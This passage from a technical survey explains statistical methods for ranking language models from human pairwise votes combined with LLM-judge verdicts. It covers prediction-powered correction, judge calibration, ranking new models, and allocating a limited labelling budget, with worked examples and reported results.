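correction from one vote = (Y − λf)/π<sub>t</sub>

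The probability π<sub>t</sub> can depend on all earlier votes, as long as the platform chooses the pair before the person votes. Given what has happened so far, each correction still has the right expected value, so the bias cancels. For Bradley-Terry scores, PP-Rank replaces Y and f with their contributions to the likelihood equations. As with Arena's weighted scores, the target doesn't depend on how often the platform shows each pair.

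Like Arena's weighting, the method requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection. The selection rule must also stabilize over time, and the votes must be independent and come from a fixed population of prompts. Arena's votes don't fully meet these conditions.

PP-Rank can set a separate weight λ for each pair of models. If the judge is poor at comparing two particular models, that pair's weight can be near zero while other pairs still benefit from the judge. With the best weights, the total variance of the scores in large samples is never higher than with human votes alone, although the variance of a single score could still rise.

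Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten models, with 10,000 simulated votes and judge predictions for another 30,000 prompts. It reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36% and narrowed the intervals by 19%. The next table shows how often nominal 90% intervals for the difference between two models' scores contained the true difference, for the worst of the 45 pairs. PPI++ is an earlier prediction-powered method that ignores selection probabilities.

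| How the platform chose pairs | Judge only | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the top five | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Rule from Arena's 2024 paper | 0% | 86% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 policy | 0% | 17% | 88% |

The results strongly support using the selection probabilities. They are weaker evidence about how much a judge would help with real votes, because the votes came from a reward model, a program that scores answers. It always produces the same result for the same two answers, whereas people often disagree, which makes their votes harder to predict.

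### Fewer expensive comparisons

If a judge makes the estimate more precise, a platform can use this gain to show some pairs less often. In PP-Rank's exploration rule, the probability of choosing pair a is

π(a) = π<sub>min</sub> + (1 − number of pairs × π<sub>min</sub>) × ρ(a)

Here ρ(a) is the probability under a rule that favours cheap comparisons, and π<sub>min</sub> ensures that every pair gets some random comparisons. PP-Rank estimates how low π<sub>min</sub> can be before a worst-case bound on the variance exceeds the bound for human votes alone.

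Sargent and colleagues tried this on four simulated models with real prices, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. Every case used 5,000 votes, and precision stayed about the same or improved slightly. The correlation in the table is between the judge's predictions and the true win probabilities on different prompts.

| Judge's correlation with true win probabilities | Reduction in the cost of running models |
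|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The headline 53% saving therefore requires a judge that knows the exact win probability on every prompt. It reduces computing costs, not the number of human votes, and it depends on one model costing over ten times as much as the others.

Even a very good judge can't eliminate the need for random human comparisons. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 votes compare models A and B, which are evenly matched and have the same win probability on every prompt. The standard error of A's win rate is about 5 percentage points, and judge verdicts can't reduce it, because only human votes can reveal the judge's error on this pair. Sargent and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair's selection probability falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can improve at the usual rate as the total number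 of votes grows, though it might still improve more slowly. The only exception is a judge that predicts every individual vote correctly, which is impossible when people disagree.

### The judge as one input to a predictor

DMLRank, the method of Frauen and colleagues, can also use a judge without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy. The simplest option is to use the judge's verdicts as the predicted win probabilities. We can also train a predictor on human votes, with the judge's verdict and features of the prompt as inputs. The debiased estimator then corrects any remaining errors.

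This can extract information that a single weight misses. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems, and the judge picks A half the time on each. People agree with the judge 80% of the time on code but disagree with it 80% of the time on poems. Overall, the verdicts are uncorrelated with the votes, so the best λ is zero and the judge doesn't reduce the number of votes we need. A predictor that uses both the verdict and the type of prompt can learn to reverse the judge's verdicts on poems. Its predictions are right 80% of the time, and we need only 64% as many votes for the same precision, given plenty of extra prompts.

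The predictor has to learn this pattern from human votes. With few votes, a flexible predictor may fit noise in the verdicts. When we know the selection probabilities, cross-fitting keeps such mistakes from biasing a win rate, but the mistakes can still widen the interval. A single weight is safer with a few hundred votes, and a learned predictor is more attractive with many thousands.

### When human votes are very scarce

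With 20 models and a few hundred votes, even the basic ranking is unstable. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use the judges' shared ranking as a starting point. They first estimate each judge's scores and position bias, and then extract the pattern μ that the judges have in common. In the simplest version, the human scores equal a constant times μ:

s<sub>human</sub> = c × μ

Human votes then have to determine only one number, c, instead of 19 score differences. But as long as c is positive, the judges alone determine the order of the models, and the votes change only the size of the gaps between their scores.

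Cai and colleagues calculate when this restriction helps, assuming μ is known. With N models and n votes, estimating all the scores from the votes adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the expected log loss per vote. Using the judges' pattern adds only about 1/(2n), plus a penalty Δ for the difference between that pattern and human preferences. For 20 models, the judges' pattern is better if Δ is below 9/n. If Δ were 0.005, for example, it would be better only with fewer than 1,800 votes.

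DIAL's adaptive version therefore fits votes and verdicts together, so the votes can also change the shared pattern. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each candidate fit would predict a held-out human vote.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three datasets, showing each pair in both orders. On Arena data, both versions of DIAL produced rankings that agreed well with one from held-out votes, even when they used few human labels. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, the adaptive version improved as human votes were added, but the version that kept the judges' order hardly improved.

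Below 800 votes, the comparison with human votes alone is less informative because some of the vote-only fits had infinite scores. A small penalty on large scores would have kept them finite and made the baseline fairer. With 800 votes or more, a simpler calibration method than DIAL raised Kendall's rank correlation by 0.017 to 0.056 over votes alone, putting about two to five more of the 190 pairs in the right order. DIAL's correlation was always within 0.013 of that method's, so much of the benefit of adding judges didn't depend on DIAL's particular approach.

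### Ranking a new model before anyone votes

ANCHOR, a method by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimates the human score of a model that has no human votes at all. It uses older models with both votes and verdicts to learn how each judge m differs from people:

log-odds(judge m picks i over j) = c<sub>m</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) + h<sub>m</sub>(features of the two answers)

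The scores θ come from human votes on the older models, c<sub>m</sub> is the judge's sensitivity, and h<sub>m</sub> is its bias towards certain kinds of answer. Judges then compare the new model with the older ones, and ANCHOR estimates the new model's score by finding the value that best fits their verdicts. A further correction, similar in purpose to DMLRank's, allows for errors in the estimated scores, sensitivities and biases.

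The key assumption is that each judge treats the new model's answers as it treated similar answers before. This may fail if the new model has a style that the features don't capture, or if it comes from the same model family as the judge. We can't check for these effects without human votes on the new model.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 Arena models, treating each in turn as new. The data included 23,284 human votes and about 188,000 judge verdicts. ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182 in log-odds, or 32 points, compared with 50 points for a Bradley-Terry fit that pooled votes and verdicts. On average, ANCHOR placed a model 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 ranks for an adapted version of Chatzi and colleagues' method.

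ANCHOR's nominal 95% intervals contained the human reference score for only 14 of the 20 models. The pooled fit's intervals contained it for 15 but were twice as wide. In simulations where ANCHOR's assumptions held, coverage was close to 95%.

The intervals contained the reference score in 14 of 20 tests, but this is an imperfect estimate of their coverage. The reference scores are estimated from a limited number of votes, and the intervals don't account for the resulting errors. The 20 tests also share most of their data, so one unusual judge could cause several misses. If the reference scores were exact and the tests independent, valid intervals would miss six or more times in only about 0.03% of experiments. A rough calculation from the number of votes suggests that errors in the reference scores would raise the expected number of misses from one to between one and two, which leaves most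 of the six unexplained.

Misspecification is therefore a serious possibility. Zhou and colleagues found that when they used all ten judges instead of a selected seven, the errors were similar but the intervals contained the reference even less often. They also found that leaving out a judge's preference for length could shift a new model's rank. Until someone tests ANCHOR against fresh votes on many new models, it is safer to treat its score as provisional and not rely on the stated 95% coverage.

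ANCHOR also needs human votes to set the scale of the scores, however many verdicts it has, because doubling all the human scores and halving every judge's sensitivity leaves the verdicts equally likely. In one simulation with 1,000 human votes, increasing the verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 greatly reduced the variance contributed by the judges but hardly changed the variance contributed by the human votes. Scale matters less for the order of two closely matched models, because rescaling barely changes a gap near zero. If the assumptions hold, extra verdicts can therefore keep helping to decide which of two such models is better, even when they no longer improve the estimate of a score.

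### How many votes a judge can save

When we estimate one win rate with prediction-powered inference, we still need at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the human votes we would need without the LLM judge, where ρ is the correlation between the votes and the judge's verdicts. This minimum assumes unlimited extra prompts and the best single weight on the verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of votes needed by a quarter, and a correlation of about 0.71 halves it.

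*LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, by Dorner and colleagues, gives a related limit for tests with correct answers. A judge that is no more accurate than the model under evaluation can save at most half of the human labels. For example, if a model gets 80% of questions right and a judge grades 80% of its answers correctly, the most informative judge of this kind catches every wrong answer but also rejects a quarter of the right ones. Its correlation with the true grades is 0.61, which saves 37.5% of the human labels. The saving approaches half as both accuracies approach 100%. A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more.

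This limit doesn't carry over directly to preference votes, which have no answer key. Their limit comes from disagreement among people. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched and that a judge predicts exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. The share of votes we still need is then twice the rate at which two people disagree about the same pair of answers. If two people disagree 25% of the time, even this ideal judge can save only half the votes. At 35%, it can save 30%.

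PP-Rank's 36% reduction in squared error is roughly equivalent to saving 36% of the votes. That saving is below both the "twice the data" limit and the most that an ideal judge could save at 25% disagreement. But PP-Rank's simulated voters never disagreed about the same two answers, so a judge of similar quality would probably save a smaller share of real votes.

DIAL and ANCHOR can save more human votes because they make stronger assumptions. DIAL's strictest version takes the order of the models from the judges, and ANCHOR needs no human votes on a new model if the judges' past biases carry over to it. If these assumptions are wrong, the savings disappear, and collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce the resulting errors.

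Before paying for a large study, an evaluator can estimate the safer kind of saving by collecting a few hundred votes on the pair of interest, running the judge on the same answers, and squaring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes. In the earlier example, the judge saved less than a quarter of the votes even though it agreed with people 75% of the time.

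## Spending a limited labelling budget

Evaluators can also save votes by choosing which models people compare and on which prompts. The best choice depends on what they want to know. Suppose there are ten models, and the average win rate falls by 5 percentage points from each rank to the next, except that the seventh and eighth models are only 1 point apart. To find the full order, an evaluator has to use most of the votes on those two. To find the best three, the evaluator can almost ignore that pair and needs roughly a twentieth as many votes. If the goal is a precise score for every model, the gaps hardly matter, because a model that wins half the time needs about 2,500 comparisons for a standard error of 1 point, however far away its nearest rival is.

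An evaluator may only need to know whether one particular model belongs to the top K. In *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, Kuang and Xia (2026) prove that as the gap between the models in places K and K + 1 shrinks, identifying the whole top group takes ever more test questions, but the number needed to decide whether a model far from the cutoff belongs to it stays bounded. Their method, PACE, skips models whose place is no longer in doubt and returns to them if it becomes uncertain again. On six benchmarks with 15 models each, PACE needed 36% to 38% fewer model runs than Khosravi and Huo's method to find the top five, and 46% to 68% fewer to decide whether one chosen model was among them. Both methods use test scores, so these figures don't show how many human votes an evaluator would save.

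### Arena's 2024 sampling rule

Chiang and colleagues wanted a precise win rate for every pair of models. Their rule draws each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v is the estimated variance of its weighted votes. If two pairs have the same v, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen next as one with 400.

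The researchers tested the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to real votes. To estimate the win rates to a given precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the rule needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. For the Bradley-Terry scores, random pairing needed 17,200 and the rule needed 16,400, only about 5% fewer. This is probably because a Bradley-Terry fit already uses votes on other pairs to estimate each score, so a few wide intervals for single pairs do little harm. The rule therefore helps much more with estimating a table of win rates than with producing a leaderboard.

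### Dropping models once their place is clear

Someone who only needs an order can stop collecting votes on a model as soon as its place is clear. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, developed a method of this kind that makes no assumption about how the win probabilities relate to one another. To find the top k models, it works as follows:

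1. Compare every unresolved model with an opponent drawn at random from all the other models.
2. Update each unresolved model's share of wins, which estimates its Borda score.
3. If a model's share is clearly above that of the best model below the cutoff, put it in the top group. If it is clearly below that of the worst model above the cutoff, rule it out.
4. Repeat until every model has a place.

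Models that already have a place still serve as opponents, so Borda scores still measure performance against all the other models. Ranking every model is the same problem with a cutoff between each pair of adjacent ranks.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is proportional to

Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/gap<sub>i</sub>²

where gap<sub>i</sub> is the distance from model i's Borda score to the nearest score on the other side of a cutoff. In the example with ten models, the sum is about 1,160 for the top three and 23,200 for the full order. Comparing random pairs throughout would cost about 100,000 in the same units for the full order, because every model would get as many votes as the hardest two need.

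Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming the Bradley-Terry model can further reduce the number of votes needed by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some win probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The saving is possible because the model lets votes on one pair inform the scores of other language models. In their simulations, two methods designed for models like Bradley-Terry often failed after some of the win probabilities were replaced with random numbers, while their own method kept working. This weakens the case for assuming Bradley-Terry to save votes, at least when the evaluator can choose the pairs. An evaluator who has to use old votes, in which many pairs were never compared, still needs some such assumption.

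The proven version of the method is very cautious. With ten models and a 5% error rate, a model needs a lead of about 14 percentage points to get a place, even after 10,000 comparisons. The researchers used a smaller margin in their simulations, about 3 points in this case, but their proof doesn't cover it.

### Deriving the best labelling probabilities

Frauen and colleagues want precise scores for all models, so they choose π<sub>jk</sub>(x), the probability that people compare models j and k on prompt x, to minimise the sum of the scores' variances. Statisticians call such a policy A-optimal.

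In the debiased estimator, each vote's correction is divided by its selection probability, so rarely labelled pairs add more variance. The part of the summed variance that depends on the policy is the average over prompts of

Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> a<sub>jk</sub>(x)/π<sub>jk</sub>(x)

For votes without ties, a<sub>jk</sub> = p(1 − p)J², where p is the probability that j beats k on the prompt and J is the derivative from the debiased estimator. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the vote, and J² measures the pair's influence on the scores.

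Let c<sub>jk</sub> be the cost of one vote on the pair. The average of Σ c<sub>jk</sub>π<sub>jk</sub>(x) must not exceed the budget. We can include this limit by giving each unit of cost a price λ, and then minimise the following for each pair and prompt separately:

a/π + λcπ

The slope with respect to π is −a/π² + λc. Setting it to zero gives

π = √(a/(λc))

We then adjust λ until the expected cost equals the budget. We raise any probability below π<sub>min</sub>, the minimum the estimator requires for every pair, to π<sub>min</sub>, and lower any value above 1 to 1. Because of the square root, a pair with four times the influence-weighted variance gets only twice as many votes, and a pair that costs four times as much gets half as many.

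The table shows how often we should label a pair of models whose votes split evenly and one whose votes split 90 to 10.

| Ranking target | Even pair : 90/10 pair |
|---|---|
| Borda score | 5 : 3 |
| Borda score, even pair costs four times as much | 5 : 6 |
| Log-odds projection | 3 : 5 |

For the Borda score, J is the same for both pairs, so only the variance of the votes matters. The square roots of the variances are 0.5 for the even pair and 0.3 for the other, so the votes are split 5 to 3. If votes on the even pair cost four times as much, its 0.5 is halved to 0.25 and the split becomes 5 to 6.

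For the log-odds projection, J is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so a is too. The square roots are now 2 and 3.33, which reverses the ratio. A pair with a 99% win rate would get five times as many votes as an even pair. This makes sense if the size of the gap matters, but it wastes money if the goal is only to learn which model is better.

Assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds on every prompt changes the allocation again. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 for model A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C and 6 to 1 for A over C. Without the assumption, the log-odds rule labels the pair A and C about a third more often than the pair A and B. With it, A and C get slightly fewer votes than either of the other pairs, because votes on the pairs that include B also help to determine the gap between A and C.

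The rule needs estimates of the win probabilities before it can choose where to collect votes, and these can come from older votes or an LLM judge. If the estimates are wrong, the rule wastes some of the budget, but the evaluator still knows the selection probabilities and can correct for them. Frauen and colleagues also derive a version for designs like Arena's, in which each prompt gets at most one pair. If every prompt gets a vote and all pairs cost the same, the probability of selecting a pair is its √a divided by the sum of √a over all pairs.

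### How much the policy saves

The saving is fairly small when every vote costs the same. With the even pair and the 90/10 pair, the best allocation reduces the relevant variance by 6% compared with splitting the votes equally. The saving can be larger when costs differ. If votes on the 90/10 pair cost four times as much, the best allocation for Borda scores would be 10 votes on the even pair for every 3 on the 90/10 pair. The variance would then be 29% lower than if we spent the same money on equal numbers of votes.

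Frauen and colleagues compared their policy with random labelling in a simulation with three models and 2,000 labels for each policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores, multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals over 50 runs.

| Ranking target | A-optimal policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.130 ± 0.031 | 0.141 ± 0.030 |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 2.861 ± 0.670 | 2.974 ± 0.585 |
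| Rank Centrality | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |

The A-optimal policy had the lower average error for all three targets, but the intervals overlap in every row. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the Borda difference is half a standard error, and the other two differences are each less than one standard error. The experiment would need about 800 runs for a Borda difference of this size to reach two standard errors. The results are compatible with the small gain that the theory predicts, and also with no gain.

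### Looking for prompts on which people agree

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, at Google Research, wanted to establish which model wins each comparison, not by how much, so they chose the opposite kind of prompt. Suppose models A and B are tested on two equally common prompts. If 90% of people prefer A on the first and 60% prefer it on the second, A's overall win rate is 75%.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
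|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 90% | 60% |
| Share of votes, to estimate A's win rate | 38% | 62% |
| Share of votes, to establish that A wins | 58% | 42% |

To estimate the win rate precisely, we should collect more votes on the second prompt. People disagree about it more, so its share of votes for A is harder to estimate. Under the Borda rule, we would also collect more votes where people disagree more.

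Collecting more votes on the first prompt is the better way to establish that A wins, because evidence builds up much faster when people agree. The method runs a betting test (an e-process) for each model and stops when the wealth in one of the tests reaches $20. With bets sized for a 75% win rate, each vote on the first prompt raises the logarithm of the wealth by 0.30 on average, while each vote on the second lowers it by 0.03.

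Choosing prompts that favour A would bias the test if the method counted their votes at face value, so after each vote it multiplies the wealth by the prompt's normal probability divided by the probability with which the method chose it. The test therefore still concerns A's win rate on the normal mix of prompts. Because the winner is unknown at the start, the method tests for evidence in favour of either model and gradually concentrates on the one that is ahead. In this example, its best choice of prompts reduces the expected number of votes from about 23 to 21.

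That calculation assumes we know how people will vote on each prompt. In practice we have to predict this, so the researchers compared several predictors on existing votes. The best predictor was an LLM, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which rated prompts using their text and earlier results without seeing the models' answers. The table shows how often each approach needed fewer votes than choosing prompts at random.

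| Prompts chosen | Predictor | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | Text embeddings | 12% | 38% | 17% |
| Strongest evidence for a winner | Text embeddings | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| Strongest evidence for a winner | LLM | 57% | 57% | 59% |

The first two rows use the same type of predictor, so they are good evidence that looking for disagreement is the wrong way to establish a winner. The LLM's advantage over random prompts is smaller and less certain. On the LMArena votes, its lead over 50% is about as large as the stated uncertainty.

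### Ranking by sorting

To rank more than two models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this test inside an ordinary sorting algorithm. Merge sort, for example, can put 46 models in order by comparing at most 213 of their 1,035 pairs. Each comparison continues until the test identifies a winner.

Pairs that would take many votes to settle get a looser error tolerance, and a wrong verdict on a nearly even pair does little harm to the ranking's overall agreement with people's preferences. On the LMArena data, the looser tolerance reduced the share of votes needed by quicksort, another sorting algorithm, from 15.0% to 9.7%. It also makes mistakes more likely among closely matched models, so it suits people poorly if they mainly want to know which of two leading models is better.

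The next table compares this version with two others. Agreement is the average share of votes that favour the higher-ranked model of a pair, and a random order would score about 50%.

| Data | Models | Sorting: votes used | Sorting: agreement | Bradley-Terry on all votes: agreement | Heckel and colleagues: votes used | Heckel and colleagues: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 72.9% | 59.8% |
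| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 64.8% | 65.4% |

The sorting method needs about 7% to 22% of the votes. It loses little agreement on PPE and UltraFeedback but more on LMArena, where it beats a random order by 11.0 points, compared with 12.6 for Bradley-Terry. The percentages depend on dataset size. If LMArena had released twice as many votes on the same pairs, the method would have needed about half the percentage.

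Heckel and colleagues' method did much worse, even though it is close to optimal in theory. The theory ignores constant factors, and the method's wide safety margins can use up a limited supply of votes before it has placed the models in the ranking. The method also ranks by Borda score, whereas the agreement measure is based on whether each pair is in the right order.

The sorting method's theoretical guarantee limits the chance of even one wrong verdict, provided that the error tolerances for all the pairs add up to a small total. A flat 5% tolerance for each comparison is much weaker, because it would allow about ten wrong verdicts on average over 213 comparisons. Even if every verdict is right, the final order can depend on the sorting algorithm when preferences contain cycles.

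An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts can use the whole method. Arena can't choose prompts because its visitors write their own, but it could still use the sorting part to decide which models to compare.

### Mixing cheap and expensive raters

An evaluator with an LLM judge also has to decide how often to pay for a human vote. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, find the best answer when a cheap rater scores every example and an expensive one scores only some. If the expensive rater is a person, the best fixed share of prompts to send for a human vote is

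share = √[(judge's cost/human cost) × D/(V − D)]

V is the variance of the human votes, and D is the average squared difference between a vote and the judge's prediction. If D is nearly as large as V, or larger, the judge isn't worth using and people should rate every prompt.

Whether the earlier judge that agreed with people 75% of the time is worth using depends on how we record its predictions. Suppose the votes are evenly split, so V is 0.25. If we record the judge's verdicts as 0 or 1, D is also 0.25 and, by the formula, the judge is not worth using. If we instead record its choices as 75% probabilities, D falls to 0.1875. With human votes at $1 and verdicts at $0.01, we should then collect human votes on about 17% of the prompts. A budget of $1,000 pays for about 945 votes and 5,460 verdicts, which together are as informative as 1,190 human votes alone.

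We can do better if we know where the judge is likely to be wrong. The best probability of asking a person about a prompt is then proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. This follows from the same trade-off between variance and cost as the A-optimal policy. Suppose the judge is 95% sure on half the prompts and 55% sure on the rest, and these probabilities are accurate. At the same prices, asking people about the best fixed share of prompts costs 31% less than using human votes alone for the same precision. Asking people 2.3 times as often about the uncertain prompts increases the saving to 39%.

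Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their policies on Arena conversations by estimating GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1. With settings learned from other pairs of models, the variable policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. But both raters were models. The expensive one was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts. People are harder to predict, so the saving on human votes would probably be smaller.

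Without votes on similar models, an evaluator has to learn the settings first. The researchers did this by collecting expensive ratings for the first 200 examples, and the gains were then smaller. If a rough estimate is enough, the expense of these first ratings can outweigh the benefit, since 100 ratings already give a typical error of 5 points. In their experiments, a fixed share helped consistently, but varying it often added little because the judge estimated its own errors poorly. An evaluator without good error estimates should therefore start with a fixed share.

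### Why every pair needs some chance of selection

All these policies save money by asking some questions less often. For win rates and Borda scores, dropping a question altogether would be a mistake, because the variance term a/π grows without limit as π approaches zero. Sargent and colleagues faced the same constraint when they reduced exploration in PP-Rank.

The A-optimal policy can make this problem worse because it uses predictions to choose which pairs to label. If a judge predicts that A beats B 99.9% of the time, the Borda rule labels that pair only about one-sixteenth as often as an even one. At a predicted 100%, it wouldn't label the pair at all without a minimum, so if people actually preferred A only 60% of the time, the error would go unnoticed. Frauen and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in some random labelling as well as setting a minimum.

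Requiring a minimum number of votes per pair is practical for a small group of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so 1,000 votes on each pair would take 190,000 votes. Arena's main board averages about 100 votes per pair, so a minimum of 100 there would leave almost no votes to allocate more cleverly.

The sorting method avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate all the win rates. It can skip most pairs by assuming, as SERPANT does, that preferences are transitive. But within each pair it tests, every prompt needs some chance of being selected, or the result would apply only to the prompts that people saw. PACE can explore at random less often over time, because it only has to decide which models belong to the top group. It runs all the models on question t with probability 1/√t, which is 10% at question 100 and 1% at question 10,000, but never zero.
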